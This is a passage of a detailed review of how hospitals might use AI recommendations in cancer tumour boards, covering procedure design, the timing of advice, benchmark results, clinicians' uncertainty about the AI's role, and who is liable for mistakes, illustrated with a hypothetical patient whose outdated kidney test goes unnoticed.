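The fourth group is the most relevant to hospitals with no board. In it, 37 surgeons, gynaecologists and family doctors from general and rural hospitals planned treatment with the AI's help. After six months, 97.1% of those still taking part rated it good or very good for treatment planning, and two-thirds said they reached a decision within 30 minutes, which none had done before. However, only 64.7% wanted to keep using it after the study. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan report no changes of diagnosis or plan for these doctors' 149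 patients. Their evidence is about speed and satisfaction, in the setting where a specialist is least likely to be there to recognise a wrong recommendation.

None of these papers reports a randomised trial, and Ivashchuk and Hovornyan describe such trials of AI in cancer care as still limited. Buhr and colleagues calculate that a tumour board trial with 240 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the board's recommendations, based on assumptions from their 17 cases. Detecting a difference in survival would take far more patients. Researchers could randomly assign cases to a board with or without AI, include older and sicker patients, and have independent specialists judge whether each later change corrected an error already visible in the records when the board met.

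## How is an AI output made an advisory input?

A hospital that calls an AI tool advisory also needs a written procedure specifying which patients the tool is for, who checks the information it receives, when the board sees the output and who can overrule it. Two hospitals can call the same tool advisory and use it very differently. In one, a pharmacist checks the AI's summary against the patient's records, the board discusses the case, and the chair then compares the board's plan with the AI's. In the other, the AI's plan appears on the screen when the coordinator reads out the patient's name, and it becomes the board's recommendation if nobody objects.

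No study appears to have tested a complete procedure of this kind in a tumour board. Researchers have tested some of the steps, mostly in other branches of medicine, and have only proposed the rest.

### Choosing the patients and checking their records

The first step is to define the tool's intended use, which covers the patients, users and decisions it is for. Mrs Hall's hospital might limit its tool to helping the colorectal board choose post-surgical chemotherapy for adults with newly diagnosed colon cancer.

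It also needs a list of excluded cases. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan suggest combining their AI with a board only for newly diagnosed patients with no other illnesses. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, advises human review of recurrent and advanced disease, because the choice of treatment depends on earlier treatment, organ function and the patient's goals. These limits fit the evidence that AI and boards disagree more often about relapsed patients. However, staff have to apply the exclusions using the same records the AI reads. A rule that excluded patients with poor kidney function would not exclude Mrs Hall, because her file contains only the old, normal result.

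Someone therefore has to check the inputs, especially if software prepares them. In *Evaluation of ONCOTIMIA*, Lorenzo, Montaña-Méndez and colleagues (2026) tested a system that fills in a lung cancer board's forms from clinical documents. The best of six LLMs completed 80% of the fields correctly. The ten patient histories were synthetic, and the researchers work for the company that developed the system, so real hospital records may well produce more errors. Even at 80%, a clinician would have to compare each form with the original documents, which would use up some of the time the software saved.

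*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* suggests that boards may need mandatory data fields at registration. These would help when a referrer leaves something out. In Mrs Hall's case, the surgeon would enter 75 millilitres a minute, the last kidney result he had. The form would look complete, and the out-of-date result would be harder to notice than a blank field.

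The form should therefore ask for the date of each result, and the board should set a maximum age for results. If the board accepted only kidney tests from the previous 14 days, it would reject Mrs Hall's and someone would order another. But if her surgeon had repeated the test 12 days before the meeting, two days before the other hospital admitted her, the board would have accepted the normal result. A phone call to ask the patient about recent illnesses and hospital stays would reveal such an admission.

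The procedure should also specify who may run the tool and how the request is worded. LLMs can give different answers to the same question, so a doctor who dislikes the first answer could otherwise keep asking until they get one they prefer.

### What the output should contain

Board members can check an AI recommendation only if they can see what it is based on. The output should list the documents the AI used and their dates, the guideline and its edition, any missing information, and how uncertain the recommendation is. If it lists "Creatinine clearance 75, measured before surgery" instead of "Kidney function normal", a pharmacist can see when the test was done and might ask for a newer result. Margarita Racsa, a radiation oncologist interviewed in CancerNetwork's *How Is AI Advancing Tumor Boards, Care Coordination, and Treatment Planning?*, suggests that AI could also show clinicians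 the exact words of the original reports so that they can interpret them themselves.

The most detailed proposal for communicating uncertainty comes from pharmacy. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* (Rose, Clemens and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework designed for patients with several illnesses who take many medicines. An LLM looks up guidelines and product information and drafts a recommendation, while fixed rules check doses, interactions and contraindications (reasons not to give a drug). The clinician sees the sources and a short rationale, and can accept, modify or reject the recommendation. If the data are incomplete or the evidence is thin, the system warns the clinician not to apply the recommendation without further review. The clinician then rechecks the data, looks for missing information or seeks more evidence.

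Kidney function is one of the framework's possible inputs. If the system had Mrs Hall's new clearance result of 24, a fixed rule against giving capecitabine below 30 would stop her prescription every time. An LLM given the same result might still fail to account for it. But if the system had only her old result of 75, the rule would allow the prescription, and nothing obvious would trigger a signal of uncertainty.

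Rose and colleagues present their framework as a blueprint. They developed it in discussions among themselves, did not involve patients, and report no results from using it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well methods of estimating uncertainty work for patients with several illnesses.

A hospital must also decide whether the AI should name one treatment or offer several. Offering several seems safer because it leaves more of the thinking to the clinician. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 228 US critical care physicians. The physicians chose fluids and blood pressure drugs for difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider,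 or up to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice.

| What the physician saw | Decisions rated optimal | If physicians had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with a single recommendation, even though the AI's recommendations were usually not optimal. The only statistically significant difference was between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid, so the experiment doesn't prove that a single recommendation is better than no AI. But it is evidence against the assumption that a list of options is safer. Some physicians who saw several options found them confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

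This result may not carry over to cancer. Many physicians improved on a poor recommendation by adjusting it slightly, for example by giving a little more fluid. A tumour board that doubts a proposed drug can't always do the same, because the alternative may be a different drug or an operation.

### When the board sees the recommendation

| Timing | What the board gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
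| Before the discussion | Members have time to check the recommendation against the records | The AI's plan may become everyone's starting point |
| During the discussion | Members can add new facts and ask questions | Checking takes time from a discussion that may last three minutes |
| After a provisional decision | Members form their own view first, and any disagreement is easy to see | Members may not want to reopen the case, or may already have moved on |

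Starting points influence experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's, and time pressure made the effect stronger. These experts had already committed to an answer, whereas a board member who sees the AI's plan first has no earlier opinion to hold on to.

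Showing the AI's answer first can nevertheless work well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view of difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the part of the test covering the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Both groups did better than the 75% that the second group scored before consulting the AI.

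The AI alone scored 87% in this trial, so doctors usually gained by moving towards its answer. If a board's AI were less accurate than its members, seeing its answer first could make their decisions worse. The trial also tested individual doctors diagnosing from written cases, whereas a tumour board is a group that chooses treatments.

Another problem with the design, which hospitals can avoid, was that doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the chat before the AI gave its opinion. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently, but the doctors' answers seem to have influenced it anyway. The AI's diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of 29 sampled cases from this group, compared with 3% of matched cases from the AI-first group. An AI opinion that copies the doctor's is of little use, and the agreement may give the doctor false confidence.

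The remedy is to run the AI before the meeting and keep its answer hidden until the board has decided. Buhr and colleagues did this in their head and neck study. Board members also did not know in advance which cases the AI had processed, and might otherwise have prepared those cases more carefully.

A simpler weakness of late advice is that people may not wait for it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for medical emergencies in which the recommendation appeared only after a spoken description of the case. Participants answered and moved on before it appeared in 103 of the 306 decisions for which a correct recommendation was due. A tumour board with 40 patients on its list could easily do the same, so the chair should not close a case until someone has read out the AI's recommendation.

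A hospital could also show members the summary of dated facts they need before the discussion, but withhold the AI's treatment recommendation until they have a provisional plan. This would protect their independence, though nobody seems to have tested it in a tumour board. Delaying the recommendation would not have helped Mrs Hall if the summary gave her kidney result without a date, because the board and the AI would have made the same mistake.

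### Who decides, and what happens when they disagree

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, discuss a case much like Mrs Hall's, in which an AI drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient with declining kidney function. The dose looks plausible, but it may not reflect the hospital's protocol, recent dose changes or the trend in the patient's blood tests. Pan and colleagues ask who has the authority to decide, verify and sign.

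Their framework assigns duties according to operational control, or what each party can change. Physicians answer for their judgement about the individual patient. The hospital answers for testing the tool locally, fitting it into clinical work and monitoring its performance. The developer answers for the model's design, its updates and the management of its known limitations. If Mrs Hall's hospital had never connected the tool to other hospitals' laboratory results, the failure would be largely the hospital's, because her oncologist could not fix that alone. The oncologist would be responsible for ignoring the new result if it was on the screen.

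Pan and colleagues also sort tasks into four tiers:

- Tier 0 covers tasks that physicians may not delegate, including chemotherapy dosing and treatment selection. The AI may provide only information or options.
- Tier 1 covers low-risk assistance that a clinician can easily check, such as summarising laboratory results.
- Tier 2 covers analysis that a physician must review and explicitly accept, such as a warning about a drug dose in a patient with poor kidneys.
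- Tier 3 covers routine actions that the AI may start under fixed rules, such as scheduling follow-up appointments.

It is unclear where a tumour board tool would fit in the framework. Treatment selection belongs to tier 0, which seems to rule out an AI that names a single treatment, but drafting a care plan belongs to tier 2, which allows one. A hospital that adopted the framework would have to decide for itself which tier applies.

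A more serious weakness is that Pan and colleagues place summaries in the low tier. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review, likewise treats summarising cases as posing minimal risk to patients. Yet Mrs Hall's problem begins with the summary. Pan and colleagues require a clinician to check summaries for accuracy, outdated information and omissions. They also move a task to a stricter tier when the data are incomplete, but this helps only if someone knows that the data are incomplete.

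Disagreement is the other reason to review a case again. Under the framework, a case goes to further review if the AI's output conflicts with guidelines, the patient's documented goals or the physician's judgement. For high-risk decisions such as changing a chemotherapy dose, the physician consults a pharmacist, nurses or other specialists but makes the final decision. The Ukrainian hospitals used a simpler rule, under which the board met again whenever its plan differed from the AI's. Either rule needs an end point, so if the board still disagrees with the AI after a second discussion, the board's recommendation should stand.

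A rule triggered only by disagreement can't catch a mistake that the board and the AI share, as they would in Mrs Hall's case. The pharmacist's review could still protect her if the hospital required it for every new chemotherapy prescription.

However, reviewing every prescription takes a lot of time and attention. The framework reserves its strictest checks for decisions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, which in cancer care includes most treatment decisions. A board that followed it literally might send nearly every patient for extra review. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards could cause delays and alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they stop paying attention. They offer the framework as a viewpoint based on existing literature and have not tested whether it improves care.

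The software can also make accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated system for mental health diagnosis, a clinician can confirm the AI's conclusion with one click but must complete a short statement to override it, which is meant to discourage impulsive changes. In a busy tumour board, this design would also give members a reason to accept a recommendation they doubted, so accepting and rejecting should take about the same effort.

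Finally, the chair can sign for the board's recommendation, but the treating clinician must sign the order, because that clinician has seen the patient. A signature that confirms a specific fact is more useful than a box marked "AI output reviewed". For example, Mrs Hall's oncologist might have to confirm that she has had a kidney test since her last illness or hospital stay. Pan and colleagues also want physicians to tell patients when AI has contributed to an important recommendation, and to invite questions. In Mrs Hall's case, that conversation could reveal the error, because she knows she has just been in another hospital.

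### Can software identify the doubtful recommendations?

If a board can't review every recommendation closely, it could use software to pick out the ones that need attention. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this ability for molecular tumour boards, which choose drugs according to genetic changes in a patient's tumour. The software receives a patient summary and a proposed drug, and must classify the proposal as supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to judge without more information. "Partially supported" means the drug suits the tumour but an oncologist must review the case first, perhaps because the patient is very frail.

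The test contains 500 synthetic cases of non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. In 200, the proposed drug is appropriate. The other 300 contain five kinds of error, with 60 cases of each:

- The drug does not match the genetic change.
- The drug has support only in another type of cancer.
- An essential fact is missing.
- The summary presents a genetic change as treatable when it is not.
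- The drug matches the tumour, but the recommendation ignores the patient's frailty or extensive earlier treatment.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, each with four kinds of prompt. They also built MTB-AuditAgent, which applies fixed rules and does not use an LLM. The table compares it with the most accurate LLM setup, GPT-4o with a checklist.

| Correct label | Cases | GPT-4o with checklist | MTB-AuditAgent |
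|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 200 | 75% | 84% |
| Partially supported | 60 | 0% | 93% |
| Unsupported | 180 | 98% | 100% |
| Insufficient information | 60 | 58% | 87% |

All eight LLM setups failed to recognise most or all partially supported recommendations, with error rates from 83.3% to 100%. GPT-4o with the checklist labelled 29 of the 60 cases unsupported, which could deny a patient a suitable drug. It labelled the other 31 supported, so a board that relied on it would have skipped the review those patients needed. Ashrafi and colleagues call the failure to recognise partial support "over-refusal", which is misleading because the model was not cautious enough in about half of the cases.

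The paper also reports that 97% of this setup's "supported" labels were correct, but the setup gave that label correctly to about 150 cases and wrongly to at least those 31, so the figure can be at most about 83%.

GPT-4o with the checklist and MTB-AuditAgent had similar overall safety scores, 90.1 and 92.4 out of 100, although GPT-4o recognised none of the 60 partially supported cases and MTB-AuditAgent recognised 56. These cases contribute directly to only 5% of the score, and a model gets full credit for them if it wrongly labels a suitable drug unsupported. A hospital that compared only the overall scores would have missed the difference in recognising these cases.

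MTB-AuditAgent's results need caution because its developers used the same evidence database to write the cases and to build the tool. When they removed five genetic profiles from the tool's database, its accuracy on the affected cases fell to 47.9%. Most of the new errors were appropriate drugs that it labelled as having insufficient information, which is at least a safe way to fail. The tool was also worse than GPT-4o with the checklist at deciding which cases to refer to a human, scoring 0.69 against 0.88 on a combined measure of missed and unnecessary referrals. The LLMs were about two years old when the researchers tested them in June and July 2026, so newer models may do better.

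Two oncologists also labelled 50 of the cases. One agreed with the intended label in all 50, but the other in only 34. In nine of the ten cases with an essential fact missing, the second oncologist did not choose "insufficient information", often because the genetic evidence seemed enough to proceed. Experienced specialists can evidently disagree about which facts are essential. A board should agree on its list of essential facts before the meeting, when nobody is under pressure to reach a decision.

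MTB-AuditAgent's list of essential facts covers disease stage, general fitness, earlier treatment and confirmation of the genetic finding, but not kidney function. If a hospital adapted the tool for colon cancer without changing the list, the tool could classify Mrs Hall's capecitabine as supported. Adding kidney function to the list would not be enough, because the tool would find her old kidney result and treat the information as complete.

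Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TumorBoard*, describe a system for brain cancer that comes closer to what Mrs Hall needs, because it records when each finding was made and whether a later one has replaced it. When they deleted a decisive finding from the records, the system deferred its recommendation in 84.2% of cases and made a harmful recommendation in 5.8%. These figures need independent confirmation, since the paper does not name the LLM it used and lists no hospital or medical school affiliations. Leaving an outdated finding in the records would also be a harder test than deleting one. For Mrs Hall, the software would have to treat a normal kidney result as missing once it was too old to rely on.

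## What happens when clinicians are unsure of the AI's role?

Even when a written procedure settles who signs the order, clinicians may still be unsure what to do with the AI's output. Suppose the AI at Mrs Hall's board proposes capecitabine, and her oncologist has doubts. The oncologist may not know how reliable the tool is for a 71-year-old, whether the hospital expects her to follow it unless she can show that it is wrong, or who will be held responsible if Mrs Hall comes to harm.

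A doctor may be unsure about only some aspects of the AI's role. For example, she may be sure that she would take the blame but not know how far to trust the tool. Each kind of uncertainty also needs a different remedy. Test results can show how much weight to give an output, but only the hospital can tell its staff that they are free to reject it, and the division of blame depends on contracts and the law.

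Clinicians who are unsure of the AI's role might defer to it, ignore it, spend extra time checking it or leave the responsibility to someone else. Researchers have observed some of these responses, mostly in simulations. In interviews, clinicians have said they fear much of the rest.

### The Shared CAIRE consultations

The most detailed evidence comes from Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a British project reported in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 21 NHS doctors to hold simulated consultations with actors playing patients. Diabetes doctors had to decide whether to start insulin, and obstetricians whether to advise a caesarean section. Each doctor saw three patients, each paired with one of six models of AI support.

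| Model | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing | Talks with the patient and decides |
| 2. Prevalent | Recommends a treatment | Accepts or replaces it after talking with the patient |
| 3. No recommendation | Highlights useful facts and risk figures | Talks with the patient and decides |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Gives the facts and a recommendation | Talks with the patient and decides |
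| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | Talks with the patient and agrees a decision | Signs it off, or rejects it and arranges a consultation |
| 6. Conversational, for quality | Talks with the patient, then passes on the conversation with a recommendation | Talks with the patient and decides |

The researchers wrote the advice in advance instead of using a real AI, so they could control when it was bad. They displayed it as the AI's output in a mock patient record. Each specialty had three patients. The AI's advice matched clinical guidance for one patient and contradicted it for another. For the third, the right course was unclear, and the AI offered only one of the reasonable options.

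The doctors generally preferred model 3, which gave facts and figures but no recommendation. Several liked seeing the risks because they couldn't remember the exact numbers. Some were uneasy about recommendations, especially those given without reasons. One obstetrician complained that the AI made a grey area "very black and white". Another pointed out that the recommendation did not account for the patient's traumatic previous birth, an important reason for her to choose a caesarean.

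Lawton and colleagues do not say how many doctors preferred model 3, and no doctor tried all six. They do not report whether model 3 led to better decisions. Independent clinicians who read transcripts of the consultations agreed with the outcome in 73% of their reviews, but the published results do not give this figure for each model. The study is therefore better evidence of what doctors found comfortable than of what was best for patients.

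The consultations it tested were also one-to-one, in diabetes and obstetrics, and no tumour board took part. At a board, a doctor who disagrees with the AI can turn to a colleague, which the doctors in these consultations could not do. Unlike a doctor in a consultation, though, board members may not know exactly who is making the decision.

### How much weight does the output deserve?

Doctors in the simulations kept asking where the AI's figures came from. They wanted references to guidelines and information about the data behind the tool. One said numbers boosted confidence but "there's always a question of where are the numbers from?"

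When clinicians are unsure of the AI's role, they often do the work again. In Shared CAIRE, model 5 was supposed to save time by letting the doctor approve a decision that the AI and the patient had already reached. Every doctor who used it called the patient in anyway, so it saved no consultations in this simulation.

Some healthcare staff who use AI say they still examine cases themselves. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews with 40 staff at one NHS trust in the West Midlands. A laboratory scientist recalled that image-analysis software had flagged red blood cells as a possible sign of a rare anaemia without giving a reason. The laboratory had to investigate by hand, and staff were unsure how far to trust the software. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in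 Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians in Belgium, seven of whom had already used AI in practice. One radiologist said the software saved no time because radiologists still examined each scan as they had before.

The extra checking may be worthwhile if it catches mistakes, but a hospital that buys a tool to save time should not count on both benefits. The Belgian physicians also thought AI could be most valuable in "gray zones", where the diagnosis is uncertain, but they trusted it least in those cases, a mismatch that would matter to a tumour board. Another radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

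Some clinicians ignore the output. One obstetrician in Shared CAIRE received both facts and a recommendation, and said afterwards that the output "just didn't change what I did or said or thought". Lawton and colleagues fear that this will become common, and that doctors who find a tool burdensome will switch it off. Their study was too short to test these predictions.

The best evidence from real cancer teams comes from a simulation, published in July 2026, with four colorectal boards in Denmark and Norway. The boards, which had 28 clinicians in total, met in their usual rooms and used the records of 24 patients who had already had surgery elsewhere. Each board held four simulated meetings and discussed six patients at each, for a total of 16 meetings and 96 decisions across the four boards.

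At one meeting the board had only the usual written case notes. At another it also had a risk model's estimate of each patient's chance of dying within a year of surgery. A third meeting used a structured display of the patient's details, and a fourth used both the display and the model. At every meeting, the board placed each patient in one of four risk groups, from A (less than 1%) to D (more than 15%).

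The published table of cases shows no sign that boards tended to defer to the model. If they did, they should have agreed with it more often when they could see its estimate. Instead, they chose a different risk group from the model's in 12 of the 48 assessments made with the estimate on display, and in 7 of the 48 made without it. Chance could explain the gap, and the counts are approximate because the table does not quite match the percentages reported elsewhere in the article.

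That is only partly reassuring, because the clinicians knew they were in a study and that no patient would suffer from a mistake. None of their hospitals used such tools routinely, so the boards had not had months to get used to one. One participant said in an interview that people who work with a system every day may question it less over time. Others predicted that patients would miss out on surgery because a high score would frighten the team. Both fears are reasonable, but the study was too short to show either effect.

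The boards' plans for the same patient could differ greatly. For one high-risk patient, one board proposed removing part of the bowel if the patient was fit for surgery, a second proposed palliative care, a third proposed either of these, and a fourth proposed radiotherapy. Each board had a different form of support for this patient, so it is impossible to tell whether the differences came from the tools or the people. But such differences help explain why the participants mainly hoped the software would make care more consistent. They thought that a patient's treatment currently depended too much on which surgeon attended.

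### Is a clinician free to disagree?

Lawton and colleagues report that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, surveyed 929 doctors. Of these, 54% said they would feel confident ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with, as did 58% of those actively using AI. Both are modest majorities, and they reflect how doctors expected to feel.

The doctors in Shared CAIRE had to disagree with an AI while a patient waited for an answer, and some found this hard. In one case, the AI suggested a vaginal birth for a woman with a vertical scar on her womb from an earlier caesarean, which is a well-established reason to avoid one. "It made me second guess myself quite a lot," her obstetrician said. A diabetes doctor who disagreed with the AI said they lost confidence, and that this lasted into the next consultation. Another felt guilty and wondered whether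 the disagreement had exposed a gap in their own knowledge.

These accounts show that disagreeing with AI can unsettle experienced doctors, but not that the doctors were right to disagree. The diabetes doctor whose confidence suffered was seeing a lorry driver, and the researchers had written AI advice for this case that agreed with clinical guidance. A colleague felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin for the same patient and would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes. Lawton and colleagues use this remark to illustrate the danger of deferring to AI, but the guidance supported starting insulin.

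Lawton and colleagues warn of "algorithmic deference". Unlike automation bias, it can affect clinicians who have checked the AI's advice and found it flawed but follow it anyway, perhaps because this seems easier to defend if something goes wrong. Lawton and colleagues find that motive especially troubling. Their participants described feeling pressure, but the published results include no clear case of a doctor knowingly choosing a worse treatment to avoid blame.

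Lawton and colleagues advise hospitals not to treat AI as a senior colleague. A junior doctor who disagrees with a consultant will usually give way, and they don't want doctors to feel the same obligation towards software. They recommend that hospitals and regulators say explicitly that nobody has to defer to an output they consider worse for the patient. They think this matters because a bad recommendation will usually be defensible but not the best choice, so a doctor who rejects it will have no obvious error to point to.

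The advice is a sound rule about authority but a less helpful guide to how much to trust the AI. An AI that outperforms most doctors on a certain type of case deserves considerable weight on those cases, even though it has no rank, while one that has never been tested on relapsed cancer deserves very little on relapsed cases. One obstetrician compared the tool to a more junior doctor, with flaws and some useful suggestions, but this comparison could lead people to dismiss good recommendations. A hospital would do better to tell its tumour board how the tool performed on similar patients and make clear that members may still reject its recommendations.

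In the Danish and Norwegian simulation, one board came close to letting a risk category decide a case. The patient had a bleeding tumour in the caecum, the first part of the large bowel, and needed repeated blood transfusions. She had several other illnesses and was in poor physical condition. Even after a transfusion, her haemoglobin was only 4.3 millimoles per litre, a little over half the lower limit of normal for a woman. All this put her in risk group D. Many members of the team questioned whether to operate, but a surgeon objected that she was bleeding.

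Most of the team changed their minds. The anaemia that made surgery look dangerous was also the reason to operate, since removing the tumour would stop the bleeding and might give the patient back some strength. The risk model counted low haemoglobin and poor fitness as separate risks, but the surgeon saw that the tumour was probably causing both.

The model may not have influenced this discussion. A colleague recalled that the exclamation came from "the first simulation", and in the first format the board saw no model and assigned the risk group itself. If it came from that format, the danger lay more in the risk category than in the software, and a board could make the same mistake with a risk score worked out on paper. With or without the model, the board relied on one person being willing to interrupt.

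The surgeon could also point to a fact that everyone in the room already had. Mrs Hall's oncologist would find it harder to object, because the reason to stop the capecitabine is in another hospital's records. She could only tell the board that she feels a 71-year-old should have a more recent kidney test. If members must justify their doubts before anyone acts on them, an objection like hers would probably have no effect.

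Clinicians also have to decide whether to tell the patient about a disagreement with the AI. In Shared CAIRE, clinicians mentioned the AI to the patient in only 12 of 53 consultations, although the 53 seem to include some without AI. One obstetrician said that telling a patient about a recommendation she had rejected would have hindered the conversation. Lawton and colleagues would leave disclosure to the clinician's discretion in most cases, but would have hospitals name critical uses that patients should always be told about. Their approach is more permissive than the framework of Pan and colleagues.

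US oncologists seem more willing to involve the patient. Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Study provides a first look at oncologists' views on ethical implications* describes a survey of more than 200 of them, published in March 2024. It asked what they would do if an AI selected a different treatment from the one they had planned to recommend. The most common answer, from 37%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. This respects the patient's right to choose, but it can also leave her to settle a disagreement that the experts have failed to resolve. Mrs Hall could say whether she preferred tablets or infusions, but she couldn't be expected to judge whether the AI's or her oncologist's assessment of her kidney function was better.

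### Who answers for the result?

The Alan Turing Institute also found that only 30% of the doctors it surveyed clearly understood who was responsible if someone made a wrong decision using AI. In Shared CAIRE, all 21 clinicians said that the clinician would be liable if a patient was harmed, and several answered just "Me".

These results are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. The survey asked about responsibility in general, which might involve the doctor, the hospital, the developer and a regulator, and a doctor can easily be unclear about how it is divided among them. The clinicians in Shared CAIRE had just sat with a patient and made a decision when the interviewer asked who would be liable for it, so they were predicting whom a court or a regulator would pursue. A doctor could answer "me" to that question and still be among the 70% who have no clear understanding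 of what the hospital and the developer would be responsible for.

Other groups gave less uniform answers, again partly because they faced different questions.

| Who answered | The question | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| 929 UK doctors (Alan Turing Institute) | Do you clearly understand who is responsible for a wrong decision made using AI? | 30% did |
| 21 clinicians in simulated consultations (Lawton and colleagues) | Who would be liable if the patient came to harm? | All said the clinician |
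| 27 clinicians who reviewed the transcripts (Lawton and colleagues) | Where would responsibility lie for harm? | The clinician, in 45% of 67 answers |
| More than 200 US oncologists (Dana-Farber Cancer Institute) | Who has responsibility for medical or legal problems from AI? | Developers 91%, physicians 47%, hospitals 43% |
| 40 staff at one NHS trust (Nouis and colleagues) | Who is accountable when AI assists a decision? | Mainly clinicians 70%, shared 57.5% |

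The reviewers in Shared CAIRE read about another clinician's consultation, and in fewer than half of their answers they held the clinician alone responsible. In other answers they named the hospital trust, said that it depended on the harm, or said that there should be an investigation first. Lawton and colleagues write of "universal agreement" that the clinician will be liable, which is true of the clinicians who held the consultations but not of the peers who reviewed them.

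The US oncologists could name more than one responsible party, and nearly all named the developer. Their answers may reflect who they think ought to be responsible more than who they think would be in practice. Nobody has asked American and British doctors the same question, so it would be wrong to conclude that American oncologists expect to escape blame while British doctors expect to take it. Doctors' expectations are also poor evidence of what courts would decide.

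The answers from the NHS trust also overlap. The 70% and the 57.5% add up to more than 100%, so at least 11 of the 40 people must have held both views. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that the doctor has the main responsibility for a patient and that the developer should answer for a faulty product. One doctor there, who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame would fall on the developers if the AI's advice was wrong. Only six of the 40 were doctors, and the others included developers and administrators, so the percentages are weak evidence of what doctors in general think.

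Cancer specialists in other European countries give similar accounts. For *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* (2025), Ancillotti, Grauman and colleagues interviewed ten physicians in six countries between May 2023 and January 2024. Most said that responsibility stays with the doctors and the team. A Dutch physician argued that doctors must decide whether a tool is good enough, and can't rely on the company that supplies it "because they are not the doctor". The Belgian physicians also held themselves responsible, but objected that they had no control over how the systems were designed. One radiologist thought that developers should take responsibility, and said the software was "not worth the money" if radiologists still had to supervise and answer for everything.

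This is the worry behind the term "liability sink". Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws heat away from a computer's processor. In their comparison, the clinician absorbs the blame for choices that the developer and the hospital made before the patient arrived. This describes a risk, and none of these studies followed a real case of harm to see who was held responsible.

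The opposite fear is that doctors will feel less responsible once a machine is involved. A French physician told Ancillotti and colleagues that doctors would find it very difficult to feel as responsible as they do today "with a bot intervening in the decision". Most of the physicians in that study were talking about hypothetical tools, and none of the studies here observed a doctor handing responsibility to an AI. In Shared CAIRE, the reverse happened. One obstetrician thought clinicians would escape responsibility only if the AI read the notes, made the decision and dealt with the patient without them. Model 5 came closest to this, and every doctor who used it stepped in.

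A tumour board might behave differently, because its members already share responsibility. At Mrs Hall's meeting, the chair might assume that the pharmacist has checked the drug, while the pharmacist assumes that the oncologist will check it in clinic. Both could sincerely say that "the clinician" is responsible and mean someone else. The interviews would not reveal this problem, because the interviewers asked which kind of party was responsible, not which person. A board can avoid it by assigning each check to a named person before the meeting ends.

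### Should the AI recommend a treatment at all?

Lawton and colleagues conclude that, for now, AI tools should give clinicians information and not recommendations. They argue that a recommendation may leave out what the patient wants and can make a difficult choice look simple, and that a doctor who disagrees with it has to spend time working out why. If the patient comes to harm, a lawyer will ask a doctor who rejected the recommendation why they did so, but Lawton and colleagues expect a doctor who followed it to be blamed too. They therefore want the law on defective products to change before hospitals use tools that recommend treatments.

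They accept that such tools may one day be useful, and would accept them sooner if the developer agreed by contract to share the losses. The MPS Foundation, which funded the project, is linked to the Medical Protection Society. The society defends doctors against negligence claims, so the focus on doctors' liability is unsurprising. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but a patient might have different priorities. If the recommendations led to better treatment, she would have little reason to go without them while lawyers settled who should pay for mistakes.

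Some of the doctors in Shared CAIRE found recommendations helpful. One said that the AI's advice on the lorry driver made them more confident, and that without it they would have had to phone a colleague or look up the national guidance. Another saw it as a quick way to check a condition that doctors might not have seen for six months. A third thought a straightforward answer was fine for a straightforward case. These are reasons to let the AI recommend treatment in routine cases, where it is also easiest to test.

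An experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues gives some support for this too. The critical care physicians they tested did best when they saw a single recommendation, although the improvement over having no AI could have been due to chance. The experiment measured the quality of doctors' choices, whereas Shared CAIRE measured which kind of support doctors liked. If preference and performance conflict, performance should count for more, but nobody has compared the two kinds of output in a tumour board using the same patients.

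Another difficulty with the advice is that information can also influence people. The risk model in the Danish and Norwegian simulation gave only information, yet participants feared that being placed in group D would be enough to deny a patient an operation. Each risk group also had a matching package of care, such as exercise and better nutrition, so the choice of group largely determined how a patient was prepared for surgery. One researcher on the study founded the company that sells the display software and holds shares in it, which is a reason for some caution about the participants' generally favourable reports.

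Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals against connecting an information tool to a protocol that then dictates the treatment, because this effectively turns the information into a recommendation. Their results may include a case of a doctor treating information as a recommendation. The doctor who felt guilty about disagreeing with the AI was using model 3, according to the label on the quotation, but model 3 made no recommendation. Either the label is wrong or the doctor inferred a recommendation from the facts on the screen.

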